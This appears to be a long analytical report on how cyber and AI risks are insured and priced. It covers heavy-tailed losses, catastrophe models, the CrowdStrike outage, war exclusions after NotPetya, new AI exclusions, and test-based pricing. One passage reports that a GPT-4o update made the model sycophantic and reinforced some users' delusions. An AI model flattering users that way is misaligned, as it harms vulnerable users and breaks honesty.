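There are good reasons to doubt that the average is infinite. No company can lose more than the world economy contains. Estimates of α depend on a handful of the largest losses and on where the researcher decides the tail begins. Public databases also overrepresent incidents large enough to make the news.

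The choice of curve also affects estimates of the average claim and of how often very large claims occur. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from a Verizon study of 69,683 claims, which used data pooled by CyberAcuView's members. Half of the claims by large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. A power law drawn through these two points has an α of about 0.7, which implies an infinite average. A lognormal curve, whose tail falls faster, fits the same two points and has an average of about $3.3 million. About one claim in 550 would exceed $1 billion under the power law, compared with about one in 8,500 under the lognormal curve.

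Policy limits protect the insurer from an infinite average loss, but they keep the largest losses out of its claims data. The modeling company Cyberwrite compared 26 well-documented incidents with the claims in the Verizon study and found losses of up to 140 times the top benchmark. Cyberwrite sells loss estimates and recommends higher limits, and the incidents are not a representative sample, but they do show that claims are a poor guide to losses above policy limits.

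This becomes a practical problem if the law requires high limits. Suppose losses start at $100,000 and follow a power law. With an α of 1.5, raising the policy limit from $10 million to $1 billion increases the insurer's expected payment per loss by only 6%. With an α of 0.7, the same change multiplies the expected payment by 4.6. An insurer whose data come from $10 million policies would have little basis for choosing between the two values of α.

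### How catastrophe models estimate shared losses

Because few shared losses have happened, cyber insurers estimate them with simulations. The details vary, but a typical model works roughly like this:

1. The modeler records each policyholder's size, industry, policy terms, and the software and suppliers it depends on. Scans of systems visible from the internet supply some of this map of dependencies.
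2. The modeler lists events that could hit many companies, such as a cloud provider failing for three days, and gives each one a yearly probability.
3. For each event, the model selects the policyholders that depend on the failed product and estimates how many would suffer a loss.
4. It estimates the size of each loss and applies the policy's deductible, limit and waiting period, which is the time a system must be down before cover begins.
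5. It repeats this for a large number of imaginary years. In 100,000 simulated years, the 500th-largest total is the 1-in-200-year loss.

The second step is the weakest because cyber modelers must estimate how often events that have never happened will occur, whereas hurricane modelers have more than a century of storm records. Dubois, Keskin and Tatar (2022), in *Cyber Risk Modeling Methods and Data Sets*, reviewed more than 200 studies and reports for actuaries. They found that methods ranged from network models to game theory, and that the main difficulties included inadequate data and correlated risks.

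Insurers could lose a lot of money if they misjudge the risk of these events. CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* puts annual worldwide cyber premiums at more than $16 billion and the combined limits of the policies at nearly $3 trillion. An event that cost insurers 1% of those limits would use up almost two years of premiums.

In Banham's *Prickly Peril*, an executive at Coalition calls models of systemic risk "highly divergent" in how much they add to premiums for catastrophes. He says they diverge because modelers know so little about the security of cloud providers. The disagreement matters especially to reinsurers, which carried more than half of insurers' cyber exposure.

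Prices may have become more consistent since the market's early years. Dubois and colleagues cite an OECD finding that in 2015 insurers' prices for the same amount of cover differed by up to 600%. In a 2020 survey of brokers and insurers, 61% reported more consistent pricing, partly because of risk models. But insurers that use the same model can make the same mistakes. CyberCube says 30 of the 40 largest American and European cyber insurers use its modeling product, so one wrong assumption in it could lead most of the market to hold too little capital for the same event.

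### How far the estimates really disagree

Trout collected published estimates of catastrophic cyber losses. They run from about £20 billion to more than $1 trillion, but they measure different things.

| Year | Losses counted | Basis | Area | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured | Probable maximum loss, chance not stated | World | £20 |
| 2015 | Economic, over five years | Chosen scenarios | United States | $1,024 |
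| 2018 | Economic | 1-in-100-year loss | World financial sector | $270–350 |
| 2019 | Insured | Chosen scenarios | United States | $23.8 |
| 2022 | Insured | Chosen scenarios | United Kingdom | £29 |
| 2023 | Economic, over five years | Chosen scenarios | United States | $1,100 |
| 2023 | Insured | 1-in-250-year loss | United States | $30 |

Economic losses include damage that no policy covers, and the five-year figures also count slower growth after the attack. Those two differences could explain most of the gap between the $1.1 trillion and $30 billion estimates for 2023. Trout suggests that accounting for such definitions may reduce the difference between the estimates to a factor of ten or less.

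A tenfold disagreement would still be serious, and the table may not show all of it. The estimates of insured losses are similar in size, at between £20 billion and £29 billion or between $23.8 billion and $30 billion, but the British figure is higher than either American one even though the British economy is only about an eighth as large. The British scenario may be much less likely, but readers can't tell from the table because a chosen scenario has no stated probability.

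The same problem affects the wider range that Banham takes from a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, an investigative agency of Congress. The report's scenario estimates for a single severe incident run from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. Most of that range may reflect how severe an incident each modeler imagined. Measuring how far modelers disagree would require giving several of them the same policies and asking each for the loss at the same probability.

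Even a moderate disagreement could have a large effect on premiums. The $30 billion event in the table adds little to expected losses, but if capital costs 10%, holding $30 billion against the event would cost $3 billion a year. That is about a third of American cyber premiums in 2025. If claims took 53% of those premiums and expenses took the same 26% as in 2021, about $2 billion was left for capital and profit. We can't tell from the premiums whether insurers need less than $3 billion, because they buy reinsurance and use the same capital to back other business, or are undercharging for catastrophes.

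### What the CrowdStrike outage tested

Modelers got a rare chance to compare their estimates with a real shared loss in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CyberCube gave the widest range for insured losses, $400 million to $1.5 billion. The insurer Parametrix, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024), estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion, according to Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike outage*.

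The overlap between these estimates is mildly reassuring, but together they span a factor of five, even though the modelers already knew what had failed and how long it took to fix. Before an event, they have to guess those things too.

Most of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage was uninsured. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500 companies, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Airlines canceled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, but fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance were affected, and many recovered before their policies' waiting periods of four to 12 hours ended. There was also no attacker, so companies avoided many of the costs of investigating a break-in and restoring data. A model that correctly predicted the extent of the outage could still get the insured loss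 badly wrong if it misjudged the repair time by a few hours.

The outage also showed that some companies' catastrophe models included only malicious events (Guy Carpenter, 2024). An insurer that relied on one of these models had no modeled charge for the accidental outage, which may have been the largest insured cyber event up to that time.

CyberCube calculated that its model would produce a loss of this size about once every two to six years, so the outage provides very little evidence about whether the model's 1-in-200-year loss is right. A year later, industry sources in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* described the financial effect as negligible but the outage as a "close call". Later failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were smaller still. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* reports that the industry calls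 such events "Kitty Cats". These events can help modelers estimate repair times and the effect of waiting periods, but they don't show how often a much longer failure will happen.

CrowdStrike's product was meant to make its users safer, and Marsh's claims data suggest that products of this kind usually do. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* concludes that a company with lower everyday losses may still warrant a higher charge for catastrophe risk, because the products that protect it also expose it to a shared failure. An insurer that gives a discount for such a product without recording who supplies it could be encouraging its customers to depend on the same supplier, whose failure would then affect many of them at once.

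### Shared flaws in software and cryptography

In October 2026 insurers faced two critical flaws in far more widely used software, the programming language PHP, which runs roughly 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws using AI. Known together as PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how details leaked while developers were still rushing to fix them. AM Best, quoted in *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026), called this the kind of systemic scenario that had long worried cyber insurers. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) adds that many companies use products that contain PHP without knowing it.

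Attackers made millions of attempts, but few claims had arrived by early November. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, reports Coalition's explanation that crashing a vulnerable server is easy but controlling one is much harder, and that an attack that works on one version of PHP often fails on another. Most of the vulnerable servers Coalition found were running old versions spread over dozens of patch levels. According to Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell*, Moody's concluded that exploitation was fragmented among many separate attackers, which made one concentrated loss less likely.

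A dependency map that only counted PHP users would therefore have overstated how many companies could be harmed at once, though it could still be right about how many are harmed eventually. Coalition expected claims to come weeks after the break-ins, and AM Best warned that attackers might wait before using their access. The variety that slowed attackers also slows repairs, because the official fixes cover the versions run by only about a third of identifiable PHP installations. Variety may not protect companies for long, either. Hinton cites a report that researchers used AI to adapt an attack in one week, a task that once took a top team months. According to Moody's, the median company it rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

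A weakness in cryptography could affect policyholders more uniformly. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so every correct implementation of an affected method has them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

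Insurers can't yet map this exposure, because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms. The timing of any losses is also uncertain. Someone could copy encrypted data now and read it years later, after the policy in force at the time of the theft has expired. Both cases show that the chance of a shared loss can change for nearly every policyholder in the middle of a policy year, after the insurer has set its prices.

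### Where AI losses could accumulate

Trout and colleagues identify several ways AI losses could hit many policyholders at once. An insurer could adapt its cyber models to some of the main ones better than to others.

| Source | How it could cause many losses | What limits it so far |
|---|---|---|
| A few model providers | An outage, faulty update or withdrawn model affects every business that relies on it | Backup arrangements with other providers, and several kinds of model at each provider |
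| Shared vulnerabilities | One attack works on agents built by different companies | Frequent updates, and no large loss beyond demonstrations |
| Interacting agents | One agent's behavior changes that of others, which react in turn | Known incidents have been brief and small |
| Legal doctrine | One ruling makes many companies liable for the same conduct | Recognized safety standards could make rulings more predictable |

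Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. If their shares were equal, a failure at one of them could affect about 270 of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example. If such a failure happened once in 100 years and cost each affected company $1 million, the capital charge would be about $26,000 per company. If half of the affected companies could switch to another provider in time, the charge would fall to about $12,500. An insurer could estimate much of this with the methods it already uses for cloud outages, if it knew which models its customers used and whether their backups worked. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this.

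A faulty update is harder to model than an outage. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because the model had become sycophantic and was reinforcing some users' delusions. The system never stopped working, so there was no clear moment when losses began, and harm to users could continue after the reversal. Models that run on a provider's own servers are more like CrowdStrike than PHP because the provider can change them for everyone at once, which spreads a mistake quickly but also allows a quick repair.

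Existing models are less useful for interacting AI agents, because a map of suppliers doesn't show how agents from different companies will respond to each other. Trout and colleagues compare the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another's sales and drive prices down within minutes. They doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

A change in the law can affect many policyholders at once even if they share no technology. Trout and colleagues say that unpredicted shifts in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. A court could hold developers liable for a kind of harm that insurers had assumed they wouldn't have to pay for, and the ruling could apply to companies using different models and clouds. For insurance against harm to third parties, legal change may be the most important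 source of correlation, and better engineering would do little to remove it.

Models of AI catastrophes are at an early stage. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's 2026 framework, which sets six families of AI events against 11 types of insurance policy. Each insurer has to fill in whether its own policies would cover those events. Meanwhile, insurers limit their total exposure to a single event mainly through exclusions and coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

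There are so few frontier developers that the capital charge would be large even if their claims had no shared cause. Suppose an insurer covers five developers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim. The pure premium is $10 million per developer. The chance of at least one claim in a year is nearly 5%, so the insurer has to hold enough capital to pay one, which adds about $19 million to each premium. A developer that halved its risk would save $5 million out of $29 million, or 17%. If one flaw or court ruling could produce claims against all five, the insurer would need up to five times as much capital.

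An insurer with only one such policy, and no other business backed by the same capital, would have to charge about $109 million, or 11% of the limit. Expected loss would account for only one percentage point of that. Trout's estimate of 6% to 10% for catastrophe cover could therefore mean either that insurers think a large claim is quite likely, or that they think it is unlikely but have no other business to offset it.

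## What exclusions remove, from cyber war to AI

An insurer has no reason to charge for a loss it will never have to pay. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million to criminal hackers and a 0.5% chance of losing the same amount to hackers working for a foreign government. If its policy covers both, the pure premium is $150,000. If the policy excludes state-backed attacks, the pure premium is $100,000, and it stays there even if the chance of a state-backed attack rises to 5%.

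This is exactly true only if everyone agrees on what the exclusion means. An insurer that expects courts to enforce its exclusion half of the time should add $25,000 to the premium for the cases it would lose. It should add the same amount if state-backed attacks are twice as likely and courts enforce the exclusion three times out of four. The premium for a policy with a disputed exclusion therefore reflects some of the risk, but an outsider can't use it to separate the chance of an attack from the chance of losing in court.

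### Silent cover and the NotPetya lawsuits

Until the late 2010s, many companies had property policies that covered every risk except those listed, and cyberattacks were not listed. Banham (2019), in *Silent No More*, gives a commercial reason for this silent cover. An insurer that named the risk would have had to charge for it or exclude it and leave customers to buy a second policy, and either way they would have paid more than its competitors' customers. Customers didn't press for clarity because they hoped they were already covered. When Britain's insurance regulator asked insurers in 2018 how much of this exposure they had, their answers ranged from none to the full limits of their policies.

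By then insurers had seen what silent cover could cost. In June 2017, hackers spread malicious software, now known as NotPetya, through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. NotPetya locked files and displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their data. It spread to at least 64 countries. It reached the American drugmaker Merck through a server in Ukraine, infecting about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000.

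Merck put its damages at about $1.4 billion (Carrier Management, 2023), nearly half of the roughly $3 billion in insured losses that the attack caused worldwide. Its 26 property policies together covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They expressly covered the corruption of data and software but did not mention cyberattacks by governments.

The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. A consultant they hired had concluded that NotPetya very likely came from people working for Russia. The insurers conceded that the attack might not be "warlike", but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will.

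A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It reasoned that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had never changed the exclusion's wording, so Merck could expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. The state's Appellate Division agreed in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and require the insurer to prove that one applies. The judges held that the ordinary meaning of the clause required military action, and that an attack on an accounting software company did not qualify.

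The judges also looked at how courts had treated similar clauses. During the Vietnam War, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down, and the insurer did not have to pay. When hijackers destroyed an empty Pan Am airliner, the insurers did have to pay, because the aircraft had no part in any warlike operation. The judges thought NotPetya was closer to the Pan Am case. They never decided whether Russia was responsible and declined to define which cyberattacks the clause would exclude.

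Eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million at that point. They later settled, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), which adds that an English court might well have reached a different conclusion. The snack maker Mondelez sued Zurich for breach of contract after Zurich used a war exclusion to reject its claim of about $100 million. That case also settled, according to a summary of Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional*, so the court did not rule on the exclusion.

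The New Jersey judges quoted an older decision, which said insurers should expect courts to read exclusions narrowly and "should have calculated their premiums accordingly". Property insurers seem not to have done so. The head of one cyber insurer told Banham that the NotPetya claims alarmed insurers' boards because their premiums clearly did not reflect the risk. Someone studying property premiums in 2016 would have found no sign of a $1.4 billion exposure at one company.

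### The Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks

According to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023), Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market in August 2022 that, from March 31, 2023, every stand-alone cyber policy had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. At a minimum, insurers had to exclude only war and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policy also had to say whether the exclusion applied to computers outside that country, and how the parties would attribute an attack to a state.

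The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. All four exclude war. The broadest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, also excludes every cyber operation by a state. Under *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, the parties can agree on a lower limit for less serious operations, but if they leave the amount blank, the policy does not cover them.

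| Model clause | State-backed attack that does major harm to a country | Damage from that attack to computers in other countries | Less serious state-backed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| No. 2 | No cover | No cover | Cover up to a lower limit, if agreed |
| No. 3 | No cover | No cover | Full cover |
| No. 4 | No cover | Full cover | Full cover |

Araullo (2026), in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*, describes the fourth clause as the most widely adopted. Outside a war, the 2023 version of *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* excludes a loss if three conditions hold:

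1. A state carried out the attack, or directed or controlled the people who did.
2. The attack had a "major detrimental impact" on a country, either on its security or defense or on its functioning, through the disruption of an essential service. Essential services include banking, health care and utilities.
3. The affected computers were in that country.

The clause contains no measure of "major", such as the number of people without power or the length of a blackout. Simmons & Simmons ask how long an impairment has to last if a country can restore its security quickly, and note that nobody has yet tested the point.

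When attributing an attack, the insurer and the policyholder have to consider any "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them. This may include an official statement by the country where the computers are, but no government has the final word. The burden of proof stays with the insurer. The association's 2021 version of the clause gave governments a larger role by making the official statement the main factor. Until it came, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference and pay nothing. After NotPetya, the CIA and the British government did not blame Russia until 2018, so policyholders could have waited more than six months for an official statement. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) is closer to this older approach. The parties look first to the harmed country's government, and if it hasn't attributed the attack, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference.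 A government may have diplomatic reasons to blame another state or to avoid doing so, and under these clauses those reasons can affect whether a company gets paid.

Even the revised clause might not have settled a claim like Merck's. Banham reports that NotPetya shut down a tenth of Ukraine's computers and some vital infrastructure, which could count as major harm. In that case the fourth clause would exclude the loss on Merck's Ukrainian server but cover its machines elsewhere. However, the clause separately excludes cyber operations that are part of a war, with no exception for computers in other countries. Russian-backed forces were already fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2017, so Merck would recover either nearly everything or nothing, depending on whether an insurer could persuade a court that NotPetya was part of that war.

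The exclusion is also an imprecise way to limit accumulation risk. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), by Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, acknowledges that some state-backed attacks are not systemic and that systemic risk can also come from other sources. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, involved no attacker. If a criminal gang blacked out a country, the exclusion would not apply, although insurers would lose as much as if a state had done it.

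Turk's bulletin tightened the rules on clauses that some insurers had used to keep cover for wartime cyberattacks on companies outside the warring countries. For policies starting from January 2025, insurers at Lloyd's can provide that cover only through a separate, explicit grant. They must also tell Lloyd's twice a year which types of clause they use, so Lloyd's can track exposure that it could not see from premiums alone.

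A harder case came in March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems at the American medical device maker Stryker. It asked for no ransom. By late March the US government had not formally attributed the attack. An insurer would struggle to argue that the attack stopped the United States from functioning, so a company in Stryker's position would have a strong claim under that part of the fourth clause. The exclusion for operations that are part of a war would be a bigger obstacle, because Handala described the attack as retaliation for a bombing.

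Large companies buy cover in layers from different insurers. Araullo cites the broker Marsh, which has found five or more war wordings in a single company's layers. Suppose a company has three layers of $20 million each and loses $60 million to a minor state-backed attack. If the middle insurer uses the first clause and the others use the fourth, $20 million of the loss is uninsured.

S&P Global reported in March that nobody had publicly disclosed a large insured cyber loss from the war. Two weeks later, Simmons & Simmons described the new wordings as largely untested. They also noted that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use war exclusions that closely resemble one written before the Second World War, so the reasoning in Merck's case remains relevant to them.

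### Infrastructure failures and widespread events

Many cyber policies also exclude failures of infrastructure that the policyholder doesn't control, such as the electricity network or the internet's main connections. This exclusion applies regardless of who or what caused the failure, so it matches accumulation risk better than one based on the attacker's identity. The usual justification is that insurers have limited capacity. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports the reinsurer's view that systemic risks such as extreme cyber accumulation by definition exceed what private insurers can carry. Limited capacity explains why some limit is necessary, but not where insurers should set it.

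Cyber insurance often covers the failure of a particular technology supplier, subject to other conditions. In November 2026 a faulty fix shut most users out of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service for 23 hours and 50 minutes. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton 2026) gives eight and 12 hours as the waiting periods that brokers typically cite. If cover starts only when the waiting period ends, an affected company could claim for just under 16 hours or just under 12. It would also have to prove that it lost income, and the modeling company Cyberwrite expects that proof to decide most claims. Proving a loss may be difficult for a business whose customers placed their orders a day later.

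Waiting periods remove short failures from the premium, while reduced limits for widespread events remove the most expensive part of large ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, an event once in 100 years cost 500 of them $1 million each, and full cover cost about $59,000 per company. Suppose the insurer now pays at most $100,000 per company for that event:

| | Full cover for the shared event | $100,000 limit for the shared event |
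|---|---|---|
| Expected total per year | $10 million | $5.5 million |
| 1-in-200-year total | about $500 million | about $55 million |
| Premium per company | about $59,000 | about $10,500 |
| Saving for a company that halves its separate risk | $2,500 (4%) | $2,500 (24%) |

The premium falls by more than 80%, although nobody is safer. Each company now bears $900,000 of the shared loss itself, but its own precautions visibly affect what it pays. The insurer has made the firm-level information easier to see by removing most of the tail information. Excluding the whole event would have the same effect to a greater degree.

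How much a reduced limit saves the insurer depends on what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers counted as one event or two. They think older tests, such as whether losses occurred close together in time and place, will work poorly for AI. If one bad dataset causes a model to make similar mistakes at hundreds of companies over several months, an insurer could plausibly count that as one event or as hundreds.

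### How insurers are excluding AI

Silent cover is harder to identify for AI than it was for cyber. Leung and colleagues point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or part of the background. For example, a false legal citation written by a chatbot could lead to a claim under a lawyer's professional liability policy. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organizers warned that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

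American insurers can now exclude generative AI risks with standard forms. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts common policy wordings, introduced three optional exclusions that took effect on January 1, 2026. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 excludes only the harms such as defamation, and CG 35 08 is for policies that cover products and completed work. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. Trout and colleagues note that this definition puts a chatbot that writes a paragraph in the same category as an agent that can move money.

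Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley filed a form that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover. The form applies to policies for company directors, professional services and people who manage others' money. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with the public descriptions of these exclusions and judged that Berkley's form excluded 39 of them. They counted only three for the standard forms, but that count was cautious and they expect the real number to be higher.

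The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed such requests this year. We can't tell from the approval rate how many policies contain an exclusion. AIG, for instance, obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it. Approval also doesn't mean that regulators consider AI uninsurable, since they mainly check insurers' finances and protect consumers.

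Two counts of what insurers cover give very different results. CSIS reproduces a table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight common types of policy. The table lists 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues found a public position on 461 combinations of threats and products, and classed 53% as covered and only 20% as excluded. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. The Geneva table marks a risk as excluded from every policy that doesn't cover it, even if another policy does. Leung and colleagues included 14 products and endorsements designed to cover AI, and often relied on insurers' marketing. Neither count is weighted by how much money is at stake.

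Insurers have acted sooner on AI than they did on state-backed cyberattacks. Nearly six years passed between NotPetya and the Lloyd's deadline, and it took a billion-dollar lawsuit to show how weak the old wording was. The standard AI exclusions took effect just over three years after the release of ChatGPT. By then, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement of September 2025 had produced an AI loss larger than Merck's, but CSIS reports that the company is paying it from its own balance sheet. By acting early, insurers may avoid a surprise like Merck's claim, but they also have fewer past losses to help them judge which parts of the risk they need to exclude.

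AI exclusions may still repeat the disputes over attribution that arose with cyber war exclusions, this time over whether the model was at fault rather than whether a state was. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the few companies that supply most AI models. The insurer would then have to establish whether a loss came from the model itself or from the way the customer set it up. This is often impossible without good technical records, and Trout and colleagues admit that in that case the exclusion would only move the uncertainty from the contract to the claim.

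Most of the worst AI scenarios fall under exclusions much older than AI. Liability and property policies usually exclude war and nuclear accidents, and many exclude chemical and biological weapons. If an insurer keeps these exclusions in an AI policy, the premium will not reflect the risk of a biological attack planned with the developer's model, however likely the attack is.

### Whether exclusions lead to better cover

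Trout and colleagues nevertheless describe AI exclusions as a healthy correction. An insurer with silent cover on its books is charging the wrong price, and its customers can't be sure they are protected. An exclusion removes both problems. Customers who still want cover can then buy it back, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects many to do so.

A buyback would also restore some of the lost information. With a target loss ratio of 60%, the company in the first example would pay about $167,000 with the exclusion for state-backed attacks and $250,000 without it. The $83,000 difference is the price of covering that risk, and implies an expected loss of $50,000. Outsiders can't see such a figure when insurers combine all risks in one premium. The figure may overstate the average company's risk, though, because companies that expect to be targets have the most reason to buy the cover back.

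Trout and colleagues concede that insurers that use an exclusion to leave a market have no clear way to return. Insurers that exclude AI stop receiving AI claims, so they don't build up the experience they would need to price the risk later.

War cover has returned to some extent. In August 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported that insurers were again covering state-backed attacks after about three years of excluding them. This supports the defense of exclusions, since an excluded risk can be sold as a separate product with its own price. But the cover returned when the biggest worry in the cyber market was that competition had made premiums too low. Insurers may have brought it back because they needed the business, even if they could not estimate the risk any better.

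Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, makes a different argument for exclusions, that companies without cover will have to adopt stronger safety standards. Losing insurance does give a company more reason to be careful if it can afford its own losses, but it changes much less for a company that would go bankrupt anyway. Riedenstein's main precedent is the spread of multifactor authentication, which cyber insurers encouraged by making it a condition of cover. An exclusion doesn't create that incentive if the company has no way to earn its cover back.

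### Who would pay for a state-linked attack using AI

In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL published four examples of AI losses, including a faulty output that harms a third party and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that AXA XL said the examples involved different policies but did not say which policy would pay for which loss. An attack on infrastructure raises even more questions about which policy would pay.

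Suppose a group with ties to a foreign government uses a commercial AI model to help it break into an electricity company, and blacks out a region for four days. The attack also spreads to a factory in another country and wipes its computers. Depending on their policies, the victims could expect roughly the following:

| Loss | Policy | Would the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity company's repairs and lost income | Cyber | Yes, unless the insurer proves both state control and major harm to the country, or that the attack was part of a war |
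| Production lost at a food company without power | Cyber | Usually not, because of the infrastructure exclusion |
| The food company's spoiled stock | Property | Not if the policy excludes cyber damage; otherwise open to dispute |
| Wiped computers at the foreign factory | Cyber | Yes under the fourth model clause, unless the attack was part of a war; no under the first three if the attack did major harm and the insurer proves state control |
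| Shareholders' suit against the electricity company's directors | Directors' liability | Probably, but an exclusion like Berkley's might apply because the attackers used AI |
| Victims' claims against the AI developer | General liability | Not if the policy contains the standard AI exclusion; otherwise only if the developer is legally liable |
| The same claims | AI liability | Only if the developer is liable, and subject to the policy's limit and its own exclusions |

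The food company's position is realistic. In October 2026 attackers took control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets and heated the food to about 50°C. The head of one supermarket group put the cost at tens of millions of euros. Hinton (2026) reports in *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says* that cyber policies rarely pay for spoiled stock. If a store's property policy also excludes cyber damage, neither premium includes a charge for this risk.

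For the electricity company, cover becomes less certain as the attack becomes more serious. Suppose its insurer has a 60% chance of proving state control. If the blackout affects one town, the insurer might have a 5% chance of proving major harm to the country, and the exclusion would apply in about 3% of cases. If the blackout affects half the country, that chance might be 95%, and the exclusion would apply in 57% of cases. The premium should include 97% of the small attack's expected insured cost but only 43% of the large one's, so it would understate the danger most for the attacks of greatest public concern.

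The developer's insurance would probably cover little of the loss. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while a long regional blackout could cost billions. The victims would also have to show that the developer was liable for what the attackers did with its model. If the developer's policy excludes state-backed attacks, its premium would not rise even if its model became much more useful to foreign governments' hackers. The premium could still reflect the risk that criminals misuse the model. Blocking requests for help with hacking would probably reduce both risks, but the developer would get a lower premium only for reducing the risk from criminals.

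## Whether testing can stand in for loss history

Insurers have paid too few AI claims to calculate a price for AI coverage from experience. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test the systems they cover and use the results in place of past losses. They think testing has an advantage even over a good claims record, because insurers can test the system a customer uses today, while past claims may involve systems no longer in use. The proposal depends on whether test failures predict claims.

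### The AI cover now on sale

One of the oldest kinds of affirmative AI cover is the performance guarantee, which Munich Re began selling in 2018. A company that sells an AI system promises its customers a certain level of accuracy, and the insurer pays if the system falls short. If the company promises that its software will catch 95% of faulty parts on a production line, the insurer can test it on thousands of parts before quoting a price. Afterward, both sides can count the misses, and nobody has to show who was at fault. Testing can replace loss history almost completely here, because the test measures the insured event itself.

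Open-ended work is harder to insure this way. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that covers losses when an AI system such as a chatbot performs worse than it did in Armilla's first assessment. If a chatbot gave wrong answers 5% of the time in that assessment and still does, it might cause an expensive loss without triggering a payment. The same year, Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re began offering Google Cloud's customers cyber policies that expressly cover the AI they run on Google's services.

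Trout and colleagues divide most current products into separate AI policies and additions to existing policies. The additions often have their own lower limits. The separate policies cover losses from invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. This cover is expensive, scarce and often narrow, and the largest users will want limits 10 to 100 times higher. But it already helps insurers learn, because they can record a claim under an AI policy as an AI loss instead of mixing it in with cyber and professional liability claims.

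AIUC, Trout's employer, maintains a standard called AIUC-1 for companies that build or use AI agents. To earn a certificate, a company's system must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. ISO 42001, a broader international standard, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark. AIUC-1 has no controls for cloud or model providers, so a certificate gives little information about a company's suppliers. A certified company could still suffer a large loss because its provider released a faulty update.

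### From failure rates to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic pricing formula:

*premium = severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

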